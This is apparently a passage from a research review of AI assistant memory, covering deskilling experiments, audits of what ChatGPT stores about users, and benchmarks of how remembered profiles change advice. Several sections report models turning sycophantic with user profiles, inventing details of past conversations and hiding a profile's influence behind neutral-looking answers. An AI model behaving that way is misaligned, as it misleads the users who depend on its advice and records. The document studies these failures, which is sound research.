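Maier, Schwabe and colleagues (2026), in *Designing Against Deskilling*, tried to change how people use an assistant without restricting it. In August 2026, 704 adults in Britain practised fractions online and then answered six test questions without help. One group had no AI, while the others had an assistant that explained how to approach a problem and gave the complete answer only when asked.

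Some participants received feedback after every practice problem that described how they had used the assistant, explained what that meant for their practice, and suggested something to notice about their understanding. Others earned 10 points for a correct answer if they had worked alone or with general guidance, but only 1 if they had asked for the complete answer. Another group received both the feedback and the points.

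| | Complete answers requested in practice | Correct in the unaided test |
|---|---|---|
| No AI | – | 65% |
| AI only | 18% | 62% |
| AI and feedback | 13% | 67% |
| AI and points | 15% | 58% |
| AI, feedback and points | 10% | 64% |

The researchers assigned people to these groups at random, so the comparisons can show cause and effect. Access to the assistant did not significantly lower test scores. Among the 558 people who had it, feedback roughly halved the odds of asking for a complete answer and raised the odds of getting a test question right by about half. Maier and colleagues had planned one-tailed tests, which gave p-values of .026 and .030. Two-tailed tests would have put both just above the usual 5% threshold. The points had no significant effect on either measure. People with feedback did about as well on the test as people who never had the assistant, so at best the feedback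 prevented a loss.

Other results are only correlations. After asking for one complete answer, people asked for the next one too in 69.7% of cases without feedback and 55.9% with it. This suggests that feedback interrupts a habit, but people who had just asked for an answer were not a random sample of their group. People who asked for more answers also did worse in the test, with the odds of a correct response falling by 32% for every extra 10% of practice problems they handed over. Missing practice might have hurt their scores, but it might equally be that people who were bad at fractions asked for more help and then did badly. The analysis adjusted for their confidence but not for their earlier skill at fractions.

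Feedback did not detectably make people better at predicting their test scores, or at being surer of their right answers than of their wrong ones. In one of the reminder experiments, by contrast, training improved people's predictions but did not change how they used reminders. A nudge at the right moment may therefore be enough to change what people do, whether or not they get better at judging their own ability.

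The unaided scores are reliable only if people actually worked without AI. The researchers excluded 11 people after asking participants at the end whether they had been honest. In Shen and Tamkin's early trials on a different online platform, between a quarter and a third of the people told to work without AI used it anyway. Shen and Tamkin later checked screen recordings.

This experiment did not test whether people catch errors, because the researchers set up the assistant to give only correct answers. Learning fractions would presumably help people check someone else's sum, but a user can't work out a dose they have neither learned nor read on the label. The equivalent of the feedback might be a note that the user has relied on the stored dose five times since last confirming it.

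### Trying first

Several experiments compare AI that gives answers immediately with AI that lets people try for themselves. *Toward Measuring AI's Effects on Skill Formation* (2026) describes a trial with about a thousand high-school mathematics students. Those with an ordinary GPT-4 tutor did 48% better in practice than students without AI, but then 17% worse in an exam without it. Maier and colleagues report that the students did not realise they had fallen behind, and that a version of the tutor that gave hints instead of answers prevented the loss. They suspect their own assistant did little harm because people had to ask explicitly for a complete answer, and fewer than 40% of the AI-only group ever did.

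Another trial, with 968 people, left the whole task to the learner. According to *Toward Measuring AI's Effects on Skill Formation*, participants practised responding to others with empathy while the AI assessed and guided them, and they improved on most measures by 0.98 standard deviations, a large gain. The two trials can't be compared directly because empathy and mathematics are too different. The benefit likely comes from people's own effort, though this is unproven because researchers could assign people a type of AI but not a way of thinking.

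Maier and colleagues cite research in which withholding answers discouraged weaker learners and made them more dependent on the system, and users can often get around the restriction. An assistant that made someone guess their dose before discussing a cold remedy would be irritating, and possibly dangerous if the person trusted the guess. Asking them to read out the current pharmacy label would be safer.

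Sam Gilbert, who ran many of the reminder experiments, doubts that AI will cause widespread loss of skills. In *Are We Losing Our Minds to AI?* (Pillay, 2026), he says that technology changes people's incentives to use an ability more than the ability itself. For example, people no longer need to memorise routes because they have maps, but they still can. That is a reasonable interpretation of hour-long experiments, but Maier and colleagues mention experienced doctors who did worse without AI after months of working with it. The distinction is also less reassuring for personal facts, because a user who is able to learn a dose but never had a reason to still won't know it.

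For judgements, such as whether to take a job, the effect of AI may depend on when people start using it. Pillay describes an experiment at the universities of Chicago and Toronto in which people analysed documents and wrote a critical argument. Having AI from the start improved their work when time was short but made it worse when they had enough time, in part because they remembered less, settled on a view too soon and stuck to the AI's first framing of the problem. People engaged more deeply with opposing views if they thought the question through before they got access to the AI.

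Persistent memory makes it harder for users to form their own view before consulting an AI assistant, because someone who first writes out the arguments about a new job offer may already have absorbed the assistant's framing of their last offer.

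## What ChatGPT stores about its users and what they know of it

People who rely on an assistant's memory need a rough idea of what it holds, but they can't easily form one when ChatGPT writes most of the record for them. Researchers have therefore examined what real records contain and, in separate studies, asked users what they expected to find in them.

### The records of 65 people

*The Algorithmic Self-Portrait* (Dash, Wu and colleagues, 2026) analysed data from 80 regular ChatGPT users, most of them in Europe or the United States. European data protection law lets people request a copy of the data a company holds about them, and these users donated their copies to the researchers. The copies showed each memory ChatGPT had saved and the message just before it. Of the 80 users, 65 had saved memories, with 2,050 in total, or about 32 each.

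To find out who had started each note, the researchers searched the user's preceding message for words such as "remember", "save" and "forget". Only 84 notes, or 4%, followed a message with such a request, and only 25 people had made one. Users had not asked for the other 96%, so they had less reason to know those notes existed. ChatGPT showed a notice when it updated its memory, but Zaman and Hoque (2026) report in *Vulnerabilities in Personalization* that the notice did not always appear in their own tests.

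According to Dash and colleagues, 28% of the notes contained personal data as European law defines it, such as a name or facts about someone's finances, and 7% contained more strictly protected data, most often about health. ChatGPT had stored health information about roughly a third of the people, although OpenAI said on its help page at the time that it had trained ChatGPT not to store such details unless asked. A user who had typed in their medicine doses therefore couldn't have told from the company's policy whether ChatGPT had kept them.

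The researchers also found that 52% of the notes described a mental state. Of those notes, 73% recorded desires, a category that includes ordinary preferences and goals, and only 14% recorded emotions. Some were more intimate, such as one that described a user as having a fear of failure, particularly about major career decisions. Users can easily tell whether a note has their name right, but it is harder to judge whether they have a fear of failure, and the description may have been true only on the evening they wrote about it.

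### Whether the notes match what people said

Dash and colleagues had a language model judge how well each note followed from the user's messages. The table gives the share of notes at each level, with examples from the paper.

| Judge's rating | Share of notes | What the user asked for | What ChatGPT saved |
|---|---|---|---|
| Stated or paraphrased | 77% | Questions to ask at the end of a job interview | The user is preparing for a job interview |
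| Inferred | 14% | Cheap meals that would give them more energy | The user wants more energy from a better diet |
| Weakly supported | 5% | "Give me bands like Nirvana" | "User likes Nirvana." |
| Unsupported | 4% | A cover letter, with a file attached | The user's name |

The bottom rating doesn't always mean that ChatGPT made something up. In the last example, the name was probably in the attached file, which the judge could not see. The researchers noticed this problem when they checked a sample by hand, but they don't say how many notes it affected.

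The Nirvana note is a guess. Most people who ask for bands like Nirvana probably like Nirvana, but some are choosing music for a friend. A wrong guess about a band does no harm, but if ChatGPT made the same kind of guess about someone who asked about their mother's blood pressure tablets, it could list the tablets as the user's own.

In another weakly supported case, a user asked ChatGPT to give somebody, apparently a fictional character, a more interesting occupation. ChatGPT saved a note that the occupation was now creative director for a sustainable fashion brand. The user's message didn't mention this job, so ChatGPT had probably recorded its own suggestion.

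If the ratings are roughly right, a person with 32 notes had about three with weak support or none. Some of those three would be correct, like the name in the file. But the judge compared each note only with what the user had typed and with earlier notes, so the ratings don't show whether a note was still true.

The paper's summary gives a different figure for faithfulness, saying that 84% of the memories are "directly grounded in user context". The 84% is the average share of words in a note that also appeared in the user's conversation or in ChatGPT's earlier notes. When the researchers compared each note with only the message just before it, the average was 47%. Matching words are weak evidence of accuracy, since a note that swapped the doses of two medicines would still match on every word. Because the comparison included earlier notes, one mistaken note could also make a later one look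 well supported. Dash and colleagues suspect that earlier notes do influence later ones.

### A larger collection

Garimella's 2026 blog post *What does ChatGPT remember about you?* covers 12,112 memories from 766 users in India, Brazil, Pakistan and elsewhere. About 65% of the memories held nothing more sensitive than a preference, a project or a way of working, such as wanting short replies. But 23 contained medical records, including one that listed six medicines, five of them with their strengths.

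ChatGPT can evidently store a full list of doses, but the post doesn't show how reliably it does so. Garimella could count the doses that ChatGPT had kept, but not the other users who had typed in doses that it didn't keep. Dash and colleagues had the users' messages as well as the notes, but they checked whether each note had a source in the messages, not whether each important message had led to a note, so their figures don't show how often ChatGPT dropped something important either. For a user who has stopped remembering a dose, a missing note matters at least as much as a wrong one.

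Garimella also looked at each person's stored memories together. Among the 577 people with at least three memories, 78 (13.5%) showed signs of relying on ChatGPT for financial advice and 64 (11.1%) for medical advice, including on dosing and drug interactions. Another 60 (10.4%) appeared to rely on it for relationship advice.

These figures could be too low, because they cover only what ChatGPT recorded, or too high, because one note about an investment question doesn't mean someone relies on ChatGPT. Even someone who asks it about a medicine every week may check each answer with a pharmacist. Still, the figures suggest that a fair number of people use ChatGPT with memory for decisions in which a wrong entry could do harm.

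GPT-5 assigned all these labels. Garimella did the analysis in a few hours with AI coding tools, for less than $10, and says the results may not be fully correct and need some checking by hand. This approach is reasonable for a first look at a large collection, but checking could change the percentages a good deal, especially the smaller ones.

### Why the counts of requests differ

Garimella found that only 0.6% of memories showed any sign that the user had asked for them, compared with 4% in Dash and colleagues' study. The gap probably comes more from the methods than from differences between the two groups of users, because Zaman and Hoque counted 4.64% in what seems to be the same collection Garimella used. Both of those studies had 766 people with memories.

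Zaman and Hoque, like Dash and colleagues, looked for requests in the user's preceding message. They searched for phrases in several languages and allowed for spelling mistakes. Garimella had GPT-5 label the memories but doesn't explain in the post how the model identified requests. If it relied mainly on the memory itself, it would have missed most requests, because "User is vegetarian" reads the same whether the user asked ChatGPT to remember it or ChatGPT took it from a recipe question.

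The two analyses also counted different things. Zaman and Hoque had 7,051 entries, apparently because they grouped the notes from each conversation together. This can't account for the gap, because their 4.64% comes to about 327 requests, which would still be 2.7% of Garimella's 12,112 memories.

Searching for words can wrongly count a question about how to save money, because it contains "save", and can miss "from now on, answer in French", which is a request to remember something but contains none of the listed words. The true share could therefore be somewhat above or below 4%. It would have to be many times higher to change the main finding that users ask for very few of the notes in their records.

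The other labels deserve more caution. When two of the researchers in Dash and colleagues' study labelled 100 notes for personal data, they agreed with each other 88% of the time but with the model only 74% of the time. Agreement on mental states was higher, at 93%. Zaman and Hoque's model found health information in 41% of the entries, yet it gave 82% of all entries a score that its instructions reserved for those with no personal health information, so at least 23% received contradictory labels. The model may have counted an age or an occupation as health information in one answer and not in the other.

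### What the visible record leaves out

All these figures describe saved memories, not the background synthesis that ChatGPT has mainly relied on since June 2026. Zaman and Hoque report that ChatGPT no longer shows users individual entries by default. As far as the two know, the data users can download no longer includes those entries either. If so, researchers can't study the new system by asking people to donate their downloaded data.

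In *What LLMs Know About Their Users*, Schneier quotes someone who found that ChatGPT's profile of them included their average message length and a rating of their recent messages, with 25% counted as good "interaction quality" and 7% as bad. The user had never told ChatGPT any of this, so remembering past conversations would not have led them to expect it.

No published audit appears to examine the new synthesis by itself. The nearest is *FORGETMENOT* (Jarin, Le and Markopoulou, 2026), which tested free accounts on five assistants in June and July 2026, while OpenAI was introducing the new system. The researchers invented two people, each with 83 personal details, from a favourite food to a medical history, and mentioned these details in ordinary conversations without asking the assistant to remember them. They then deleted the chats but kept the memory. To check what was left, they read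 whatever record the assistant showed, asked it "What do you remember about me?", and asked about each detail by name. The details were deliberately unusual, so a correct answer was unlikely to be a guess.

| Share of the 83 details found | In the visible record | By asking a general question | By asking about each detail | By any of the three |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| ChatGPT | 40% | 31% | 71% | 81% |
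| Copilot | None | 18% | 35% | 40% |
| Gemini | None | 17% | 30% | 34% |
| Claude | 25% | 6% | 25% | 31% |

ChatGPT's visible record held only about half of the details that the researchers eventually found, and asking the general question turned up even fewer. OpenAI suggests that users ask ChatGPT if they want to know more about part of their memory summary. The audit partly supports this advice, because questions about particular details worked best. But users can ask such questions only if they remember that they might have mentioned the detail, so someone who has forgotten telling ChatGPT about a medicine won't think to ask whether it is stored.

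Asking ChatGPT once isn't a reliable test of what it has stored either. The researchers counted a detail as stored if the assistant produced it at least once, and ChatGPT gave the right detail in only 35% of its answers to the questions about particular details. Some of the failures must have concerned details it had stored, so if ChatGPT fails to give a dose when asked, the dose may still be in its memory and affect a later answer.

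Claude's visible record contained as many details as the researchers could get by asking about each one, which fits Anthropic's statement that users can see everything Claude remembers. Claude's users can therefore get a more accurate idea of what it has stored than ChatGPT's users can, by reading one page. But more than two-thirds of the details could not be found anywhere in Claude, compared with about a fifth for ChatGPT, so users would be wrong to assume that Claude had kept most of what they said.

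The researchers next deleted the memories too, waited 48 hours and asked again. ChatGPT still gave the right detail in 27% of its answers, compared with less than 1% for Claude and none for Gemini. The researchers had emptied ChatGPT's list of saved memories, so the details may have survived in the background synthesis, but the audit can't separate the two systems. It also used only two invented people, who disclosed far more in a few conversations than most users would. The percentages may not apply to ordinary accounts, but the assistant can probably still produce details about ordinary users that they can't see in their saved memories.

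### What users expected to find

For *AI Never Forgets*, Chen, Molina and colleagues (2026) interviewed 20 ChatGPT users about the memory feature. Most had been wrong about what ChatGPT remembered about them and were unpleasantly surprised when they found out. They wanted to see and control more of it.

The interviews can't show how wrong the records are, and users' surprise is a better guide to some errors than to others. People who look at their record may be startled by an unexpected entry, but they can easily overlook a missing dose.

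The users also thought that ChatGPT's memory, unlike a person's, was detailed and accurate, and that ChatGPT did not forget. These beliefs are risky because trust in a saved copy led people in the file experiments to remember less and overlook false entries. Jarin and colleagues found that ChatGPT failed to keep about a fifth of what their invented users said, and that 9% of the notes in the donated records had weak support or none.

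*Cybersecurity Assessment of ChatGPT's Memory Feature*, an undated student poster by Ghimire, Dhungana and colleagues at Northern Kentucky University, reports a survey of 150 people conducted soon after the feature appeared. Many had used ChatGPT extensively without knowing it had a memory. Others had heard of the feature, but most respondents didn't know in detail how to manage it. Awareness may well have risen since, as memory has become a more prominent part of ChatGPT.

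The students also examined the memories in 50 accounts (55 elsewhere in the poster), most of which belonged to college students. These accounts held 297 pieces of information, an average of fewer than six each, mainly about interests, education, jobs and preferences. According to the poster, 11% were low in accuracy, 20% were poor in security, meaning that they put the user's privacy at risk, and 18% were irrelevant to the user's needs. Only 38% were good on all three counts. Many entries must therefore have fallen between good and poor on at least one count.

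The poster defines accuracy as how well the information represents the user, which is closer to what matters for oversight than whether it matches old messages. A model judge could accept a note that someone likes Nirvana even if the note misrepresents that person. But the poster doesn't make clear whether the account holders or the students rated the accuracy. Only the account holders could have recognised an outdated dose or a mistaken preference, and only if they remembered the correct one.

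### How often people notice the memory at work

People might learn what an assistant remembers by using it, as couples learn what each other remembers by living together. An August 2026 study by Sumida, Inoue and Kawahara, in *MemUse*, suggests that this would be slow. For four months, 40 people kept a diary by chatting with Luke, an AI companion the researchers had built. In each session, the software randomly gave Luke one of seven amounts of memory, ranging from a summary of earlier conversations to that summary plus everything the person and Luke had said before.

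More memory raised Luke's accuracy on factual questions about earlier conversations from 20% to 70%, but people's ratings of their sessions did not change. The researchers analysed ratings from 29 participants, after excluding people who gave nearly the same score every time and two whose diary entries looked copied or generated by AI. Since even the smallest memory included a summary, the result doesn't show that people would be just as happy with no memory.

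This is partly because memory seldom came up. The researchers looked for moments when a user asked whether Luke remembered something, referred back to an earlier conversation or reacted to being remembered, and for moments when Luke raised an earlier topic. They found 147 such moments, in about 3.5% of sessions. The count misses replies that memory improved without anyone mentioning it.

In 48 sessions where users referred back to something, they gave higher ratings when Luke's reply showed that it remembered, by about half a standard deviation relative to each person's usual ratings. So memory may affect satisfaction mainly when people are counting on it. The evidence is modest, because the sessions came from only 16 people and the result was barely statistically significant (p = .046). The researchers also didn't control whether Luke showed that it remembered, so something else about those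 conversations might have pleased people.

User satisfaction is therefore a poor measure of whether an assistant's records are accurate. An assistant could lose its record of a user's medicine doses in March and keep getting good ratings until the user catches a cold in November and needs to look them up. A company that relied on ratings to improve the assistant's memory would learn little about how well it keeps facts that users need once a year.

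The study also found that Luke often failed to mention what it could recall. One user planned to relax with music Luke had recommended the other day. Luke had the full history of their conversations and could name the musicians when the researchers asked directly, but its reply only wished the user a peaceful moment. Across 72 such moments, the same model with the full history answered 79% of direct questions correctly but used only 8% of those facts in its natural replies. Newer models more often showed that they remembered the topic, but giving them more of the history didn't make them do so more reliably.

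Someone who judged Luke's memory by what it brought up would therefore think it held much less than it did. They could also overestimate its memory, because the model made up details of an earlier conversation in about 24% of those natural replies and said it didn't remember in only 3%. During the diary study, one user asked Luke about an earlier conversation on Brittany, and Luke replied that they had never discussed it. The user was right, but a less confident person might have believed Luke.

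### The directory a user would need

Couples can manage by knowing which topics each partner remembers, but that is less useful with ChatGPT. ChatGPT may have stored one medicine and not another, or a medicine's name without the dose, so knowing that it "remembers health" doesn't tell the user whether to rely on it when choosing a cold remedy. For the few facts where a mistake could be harmful, users need to know whether the fact is stored, what the entry says, when ChatGPT last updated it, and whether it came from something they said or from a guess.

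Users of ChatGPT can't get all of this from the memory page or from conversation, but for most facts they can manage with two cautious assumptions. To protect their privacy, they can assume that ChatGPT may keep anything they tell it. Before they stop remembering something themselves, they can assume that ChatGPT may not have kept it, which gives them a reason to hold on to records such as the pharmacy label.

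It is unknown how many people already behave this way, because none of these studies tested what users remembered. The audits show what was in the records, and the interviews and survey show what people believed about those records. For example, a person whose notes suggest they rely on ChatGPT for medical advice may know all their doses by heart, and someone who was shocked to find a medicine on the list may have forgotten the dose long before ChatGPT saved it.

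The donation studies could almost have found this out, since they had the records of people who had agreed to take part in research. Before looking at the records, the researchers could have asked each person to write down their medicines, important dates and reasons for recent decisions, and to say which of these they thought ChatGPT had stored. Comparing the answers with the record and with a pharmacy label or lease would have shown what people had forgotten, what they wrongly believed was on file and which errors they could catch, but not whether ChatGPT had caused the forgetting.

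## Tests of how remembered details change an assistant's advice

The audits of ChatGPT's records show what it has stored, but not whether a stored fact makes its advice better or worse. To test this, researchers ask a model the same question with no memory, with a relevant memory, and with an irrelevant one. Everything else stays the same, so a consistent difference between the answers must come from the memory. Researchers need several answers under each condition because a model may answer the same question differently each time.

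### Two questions, each asked three ways

Suppose one of our user's two medicines is warfarin, which makes blood clot less easily, and they ask which painkiller to take for a cold. Without memory, the assistant might suggest paracetamol or ibuprofen and add that people on certain medicines should check with a pharmacist first. If it remembers the warfarin, it can rule out ibuprofen, because taking the two together raises the risk of serious bleeding. If it remembers only that the user's toddler loves jellyfish, it should give the same answer as it would without memory.

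Remembering that a user takes warfarin improves the assistant's advice, especially for someone who skips general warnings. But if the assistant hasn't stored a second medicine the user takes, its personalized answer may omit the general warning that would have covered both.

Suppose the user turned down a job offer partly because of the commute, and a year later asks what jobs to look for. Without memory, the assistant might list employers in the nearest city, remote work and retraining. With "prefers short commutes" on record, it might name only a few firms nearby. The shorter list is helpful if the preference still holds. But if the user has since moved next to a railway station, the assistant has left out jobs they would have wanted, and they can't object because they never saw them. The detail about the jellyfish should again have no effect on the answer.

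### Errors avoided and preferences kept

In *PersistBench*, Pulipaka, Chen and colleagues (2026) gave 18 models short lists of memories about invented users. In 100 of the cases, a good answer depended on the list, for example on a constraint the user had mentioned before. A model failed if it didn't use all the relevant memories. Claude Opus 4.5 failed in 2% of these cases, Gemini 3 Pro in 4% and GPT-5.2 in 23%. The best models could therefore nearly always use the relevant memories they were given.

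Before a remembered detail can change an assistant's advice, the assistant has to find it, which is difficult. *PersonaMem-v3*, published in August 2026, sets tasks that draw on a user's history across several platforms, such as keeping track of changed preferences. Claude Opus 4.8 scored highest at 53.7%, followed by GPT-5.5 at 53.4%. *Know It, Act on It* (2026) warns that an assistant may have health information but not use it, so one with a user's warfarin prescription on file might still suggest ibuprofen.

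Memory also spares people from repeating how they like an assistant to work with them. *Why Bother Me Again?* (October 2026) compares agents that keep a file of notes with agents that have no memory, and scores how well their behaviour fits each user's preferences, from 1 to 5. With notes, GPT-5.6 Sol's average score rose from 3.02 to 3.47, and its score improved for all four users. Across four models, scores rose in 13 of the 16 user-model pairs and fell in the other three.

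People don't always prefer answers that use what an assistant remembers about them. In *Memory-Aware Reward Modeling* (October 2026), 87 people compared pairs of answers to questions from their own ChatGPT histories. The same model wrote both answers, but for one it also had nine entries from a profile of that person. The researchers varied how strongly they told the model to use these entries.

| Instruction to the model | Preferred the answer with memory | Preferred the answer without | About the same |
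|---|---|---|---|
| Use memory only if it would clearly help | 43% | 41% | 16% |
| Use memory where relevant | 39% | 42% | 19% |
| Use memory whenever possible | 35% | 49% | 16% |

The value of memory depends on how the model uses it. With the middle instruction, people preferred answers with memory by 48% to 37% when Claude Opus 5 wrote them and by 44% to 35% when GPT-5.2 did, but they preferred answers without it by 60% to 31% when Gemini 3.1 Pro did.

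These figures cover only 15 of each person's 100 questions, which the researchers picked because memory made the most difference there. When ten people judged the same pairs again three days later, they made the same choice only 68% of the time. People can also prefer a worse answer, such as a friendly one based on an outdated dose.

Models that act as judges choose answers with memory more often than people do. Where people had a clear preference, they chose the answer with memory 45% of the time, while GPT-5.2 chose it 67% of the time. A company that relied on such a judge could easily overrate its own memory feature.

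### Profiles that make a model more agreeable

Jain, Park and colleagues (2025), in *Interaction Context Often Increases Sycophancy in LLMs*, tested whether models that know a user well will tell them when they are wrong. They had 38 American students use a chatbot for two weeks, asking an average of 90 questions each. They then took ten personal conflicts from a Reddit forum whose members had judged the writer to be at fault. They rewrote these so that any student might have asked about them, and put them to five models.

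An answer counted as sycophantic (too eager to please) if it gave no hint that the person had done something wrong. The models answered without any context, with a student's whole conversation history, and with a memory profile condensed from that history. The changes below are in percentage points.

| Model | Sycophantic answers without context | Change with the whole history | Change with a memory profile |
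|---|---|---|---|
| Gemini 2.5 Pro | 30% | +12 | +45 |
| Claude Sonnet 4 | 36% | +2 | +33 |
| GPT-4.1 Mini | 73% | +4 | +16 |
| Llama 4 Scout | 61% | +25 | Not significant |
| GPT-5.1 | 41% | Not significant | Not significant |

For three of the models, the short profile had a much larger effect than the full conversations it was based on. Jain and colleagues think the instruction to personalise that came with the profile may have mattered more than the facts in it. Some models also became more agreeable after long conversations unrelated to the student, by 9 points for Gemini 2.5 Pro and 15 for Llama 4 Scout, so part of the effect comes from simply having a long history.

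GPT-5.1 is evidence that memory doesn't have to make a model more agreeable. The companies don't give outsiders direct access to their memory systems, so the researchers had to build their own profiles. ChatGPT or Claude might behave differently with profiles that those assistants had written themselves. If the pattern carries over, a user who asks whether they were wrong to refuse the job is more likely to hear that they were right when the assistant has a profile of them.

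Memories can affect factual answers too. In *MemSyco-Bench*, published in July 2026, Xiang, Chen and colleagues asked models factual questions alone and then after a natural-sounding memory that pointed to a wrong answer. For example, a user might recall learning at school that the Great Wall is visible from space. DeepSeek-V4-Flash got 56% of the questions right without these memories and 40% with them, the largest fall among three models.

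*PersistBench* has much higher failure rates for sycophancy: 59% for GPT-5.2, 88% for Claude Opus 4.5 and 100% for Gemini 3 Pro. These rates don't represent ordinary use, because Pulipaka and colleagues searched automatically for cases that made models fail and counted a case as a failure if any one of three answers was bad. Still, failures fell substantially when they removed the memories, so the memories were responsible for many of them.

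When Wang, Wu and colleagues (2026) reversed the preference in a user's profile in *Evaluating the Hidden Costs of Personalization in Large Language Models*, the model's answer also reversed in 94.8% of cases. They seem to have chosen cases that had already produced sycophantic answers, so the share would be lower for ordinary questions. But the result shows how much an answer can depend on a single remembered preference. If memory synthesis had recorded that our user enjoys demanding roles instead of avoiding them, the assistant might have argued just as fluently for taking the job.

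### Profiles that change how a model reads emotions

Some questions have the same right answer no matter who is using the assistant. In one item from a standard test of emotional understanding, Kevin unexpectedly learns that he will be promoted, and the right answer for what he is most likely to feel is joy.

Fang, Xu and colleagues (2025), in *The Personalization Trap*, gave this test to 15 models. They added profiles of invented users. Each user had an advantaged version, with money and useful connections, and a disadvantaged version. Performance changed significantly in 11 of the models, nearly always for the worse.

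| Correct answers | No profile | Advantaged user | Disadvantaged user |
|---|---|---|---|
| Claude 3.7 Sonnet | 91% | 80% | 77% |
| DeepSeek-R1 | 85% | 82% | 77% |
| Llama 3.2 90B | 85% | 65% | 62% |
| GPT-OSS 20B | 64% | 70% | 69% |

The test had only 33 questions, after the researchers dropped nine whose answers might reasonably depend on a person's background. Claude 3.7 Sonnet answered about four fewer questions correctly when it had a user profile. Its scores for rich and poor users differed by only about one question, although that gap is the more troubling result.

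The researchers also tested the models' advice with questions such as what to do about feeling anxious before a presentation. Each model chose one of four reactions that experts had ranked. Claude 3.7 Sonnet did worse when the profile described a woman or a non-binary person than when it described a man.

Some differences in advice could be justified, because a single parent with two jobs can't follow every suggestion that suits a wealthy executive. The researchers again dropped nine questions for this reason, so the remaining differences are hard to defend as tailoring. But because the test only includes questions where identity shouldn't matter, it can't show how much a profile helps when identity is relevant.

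### Stray details and missing options

*PersistBench* also has 200 cases in which a memory from one part of life might intrude on a question about another. This happened in 4% of cases with GPT-5.2, 18% with Claude Opus 4.5 and 60% with Gemini 3 Pro. Memories of school and upbringing intruded most often on health questions. When the researchers swapped in random memories from other cases, failures fell to between a half and a twelfth of their former level. Models were thus more likely to bring in a memory with an apparent connection to the question than one chosen at random.

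The software that selects memories causes part of the problem. Hu, Long and colleagues (2026) found in *OP-Bench* that memory systems kept retrieving entries even when none were relevant, and that models gave those entries more than twice as much weight as the question, after allowing for length. Every memory system they tested made models overuse personal details, and elaborate systems that summarised the user tended to do worse than a simple search of past conversations.

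Stricter selection can also exclude helpful memories. Pulipaka and colleagues tested a filter that passed on only memories close enough in meaning to the question. At the strictest setting, intrusions fell from 50% to none, but failures to use a helpful memory rose from 20% to 97%. That filter would exclude the old job offer when the user asks about a cold, but it would probably exclude the warfarin too.

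Users can see a stray detail in an assistant's advice, but they can't see a useful option that was left out. Wang and colleagues measured these omissions in August 2026. They combined 100 open requests for advice with 50 invented people, pooled the suggestions that models made, and marked which suggestions would be useful to each person. They then checked how many of the useful suggestions appeared when a model was given the person's profile or past conversations.

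| Useful suggestions included | No context | Past conversations | Profile |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.4 | 87% | 66% | 34% |
| Claude Sonnet 4.6 | 86% | 46% | 40% |
| Gemini 2.5 Pro | 71% | 54% | 37% |

The same thing happened to our user's list of jobs, on a smaller scale. The missing suggestions also varied with the person's age, gender and health, following social stereotypes.

The test was likely to make memory look bad, because the researchers wrote past conversations that resembled the question but contained nothing that would answer it. A shorter list can also be better if the model explains each option well. However, the researchers had counted every omitted suggestion in these figures as useful to that particular person, so the model had not just left out unsuitable ideas.

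### After the facts change

A memory can be relevant but out of date. *From Recall to Forgetting* (Uddin, Shubham and colleagues, April 2026) introduced Memora, a benchmark that tests whether models and memory systems keep up with changes. It simulates ten people who talk to an assistant over a week, a month or a quarter. The quarterly version has about 2,000 conversations per person, in which people add, change and withdraw facts about their preferences, activities and goals.

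There are three kinds of questions. Remembering means retrieving stored information, such as a current list of tasks. Reasoning means combining several entries, for example to work out how much of a grocery budget is left. Recommending means suggesting something that fits the person's present tastes, such as a film for someone who has grown bored with Christopher Nolan.

Most memory tests only check whether the right fact appears in the answer, but Memora also deducts points for outdated ones. Let P be the share of required current facts that the answer includes, and A the share of outdated facts that it avoids. Let λ be the number of outdated facts divided by the number of both kinds. The score is

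max(0, P − λ(1 − A))

Suppose the only current fact is a new dose and the only outdated one is the old dose, so λ is 1/2. An answer scores 1 if it gives only the new dose, 0 if it gives only the old one, and 1/2 if it gives both. The score of 1/2 is generous if the answer doesn't make clear which dose is current.

The table gives scores out of 100 for the quarterly version. The three models read as much of the conversation history as they could take in at once. The last row gives the best score that any of six memory systems got on each task. All six used the older GPT-4o mini to write their answers.

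| | Remembering | Recommending | Reasoning |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.2 | 23 | 53 | 1 |
| Claude Sonnet 4.5 | 21 | 44 | 6 |
| Gemini 3 Pro | 17 | 53 | 4 |
| Best memory system | 41 | 46 | 11 |

Memory systems scored much higher on remembering, but their scores fell as the history grew. A-Mem had the best quarterly score for remembering, and it had scored 72 on the weekly version. The models scored low partly because three months of conversation did not fit in their context windows, which left out some of the facts. Recommending allows more acceptable answers than the other tasks, since many different films might suit the same person.

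Uddin and colleagues read 25 wrong recommendations and 25 reasoning errors, each set from the memory system that did best on that task. Sixteen of the wrong recommendations relied on an outdated preference. For example, the system offered a historical biography to someone who had moved from non-fiction to contemporary novels. All 25 reasoning errors involved missing entries, such as expenses that the system had failed to retrieve. An outdated preference may therefore explain an odd recommendation, while an odd total may be due to missing entries.

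A model may not use a new fact even when it is stored. In tests by Xiang and colleagues with Qwen3-8B, a small model, A-Mem retrieved both the old and the new preference in 99% of cases, but the model answered correctly in only 24% of those. With another system, Mem0, the model was right 53% of the time when it was given only the new preference and 26% when it was given both. Software that keeps old entries alongside new ones therefore has to make clear to the model which is current. Both benchmarks cover only changes that came up in conversation, which our user's halved dose did not.

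### Checking advice when the memory is hidden

A user who knows that the remembered detail "prefers short commutes" shaped a list of jobs can discount the list or ask for a wider one. A user who doesn't know has to judge the advice by how it reads, which may not help. In *DRIFTLENS*, Fang, Xu and colleagues (2026) gave four models stored facts about a user, such as age, occupation or disability, and compared the models' written reasoning with and without those facts. The reasoning changed noticeably even when the final answers remained fluent and plausible.

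When Xiang and colleagues asked DeepSeek-V4-Flash whether it was sure of its answers, its performance fell by an average of 10 to 28 points, depending on how it got its memories. They conclude that the question reinforced answers that memory had already shaped. The drop may also have occurred because models often abandon correct answers when challenged. The second answer draws on the same memories as the first, so a user who doubts an answer doesn't get an independent check by asking if the assistant is sure.

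Leading questions are riskier still. In *OP-Bench*, Hu and colleagues asked models about plausible events that had never happened to the user. On a scale where 100 means complete resistance to the false memory, GPT-4o mini scored 68 with no memory and between 22 and 27 with the various memory systems. Memory makes the test harder because the model has to detect that the event is missing from its record, whereas a model with no record can easily deny knowing about it. It is therefore better to ask "What dose do you have for me?" than "My dose is 20 milligrams, isn't it?", though neither question can replace checking the pharmacy label.

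Telling a model to be more careful with remembered details can hide their influence on its advice without removing it. Wang and colleagues had models consider whether they needed the user's profile and past conversations before answering. Claude Haiku 4.5's score for leaving out irrelevant personal details rose from 16 to 91 out of 100, but the share of useful suggestions it included rose only from 31% to 39%. Its answers remained almost as narrow while looking much less personal, so a user would have had little sign that a profile had influenced them.

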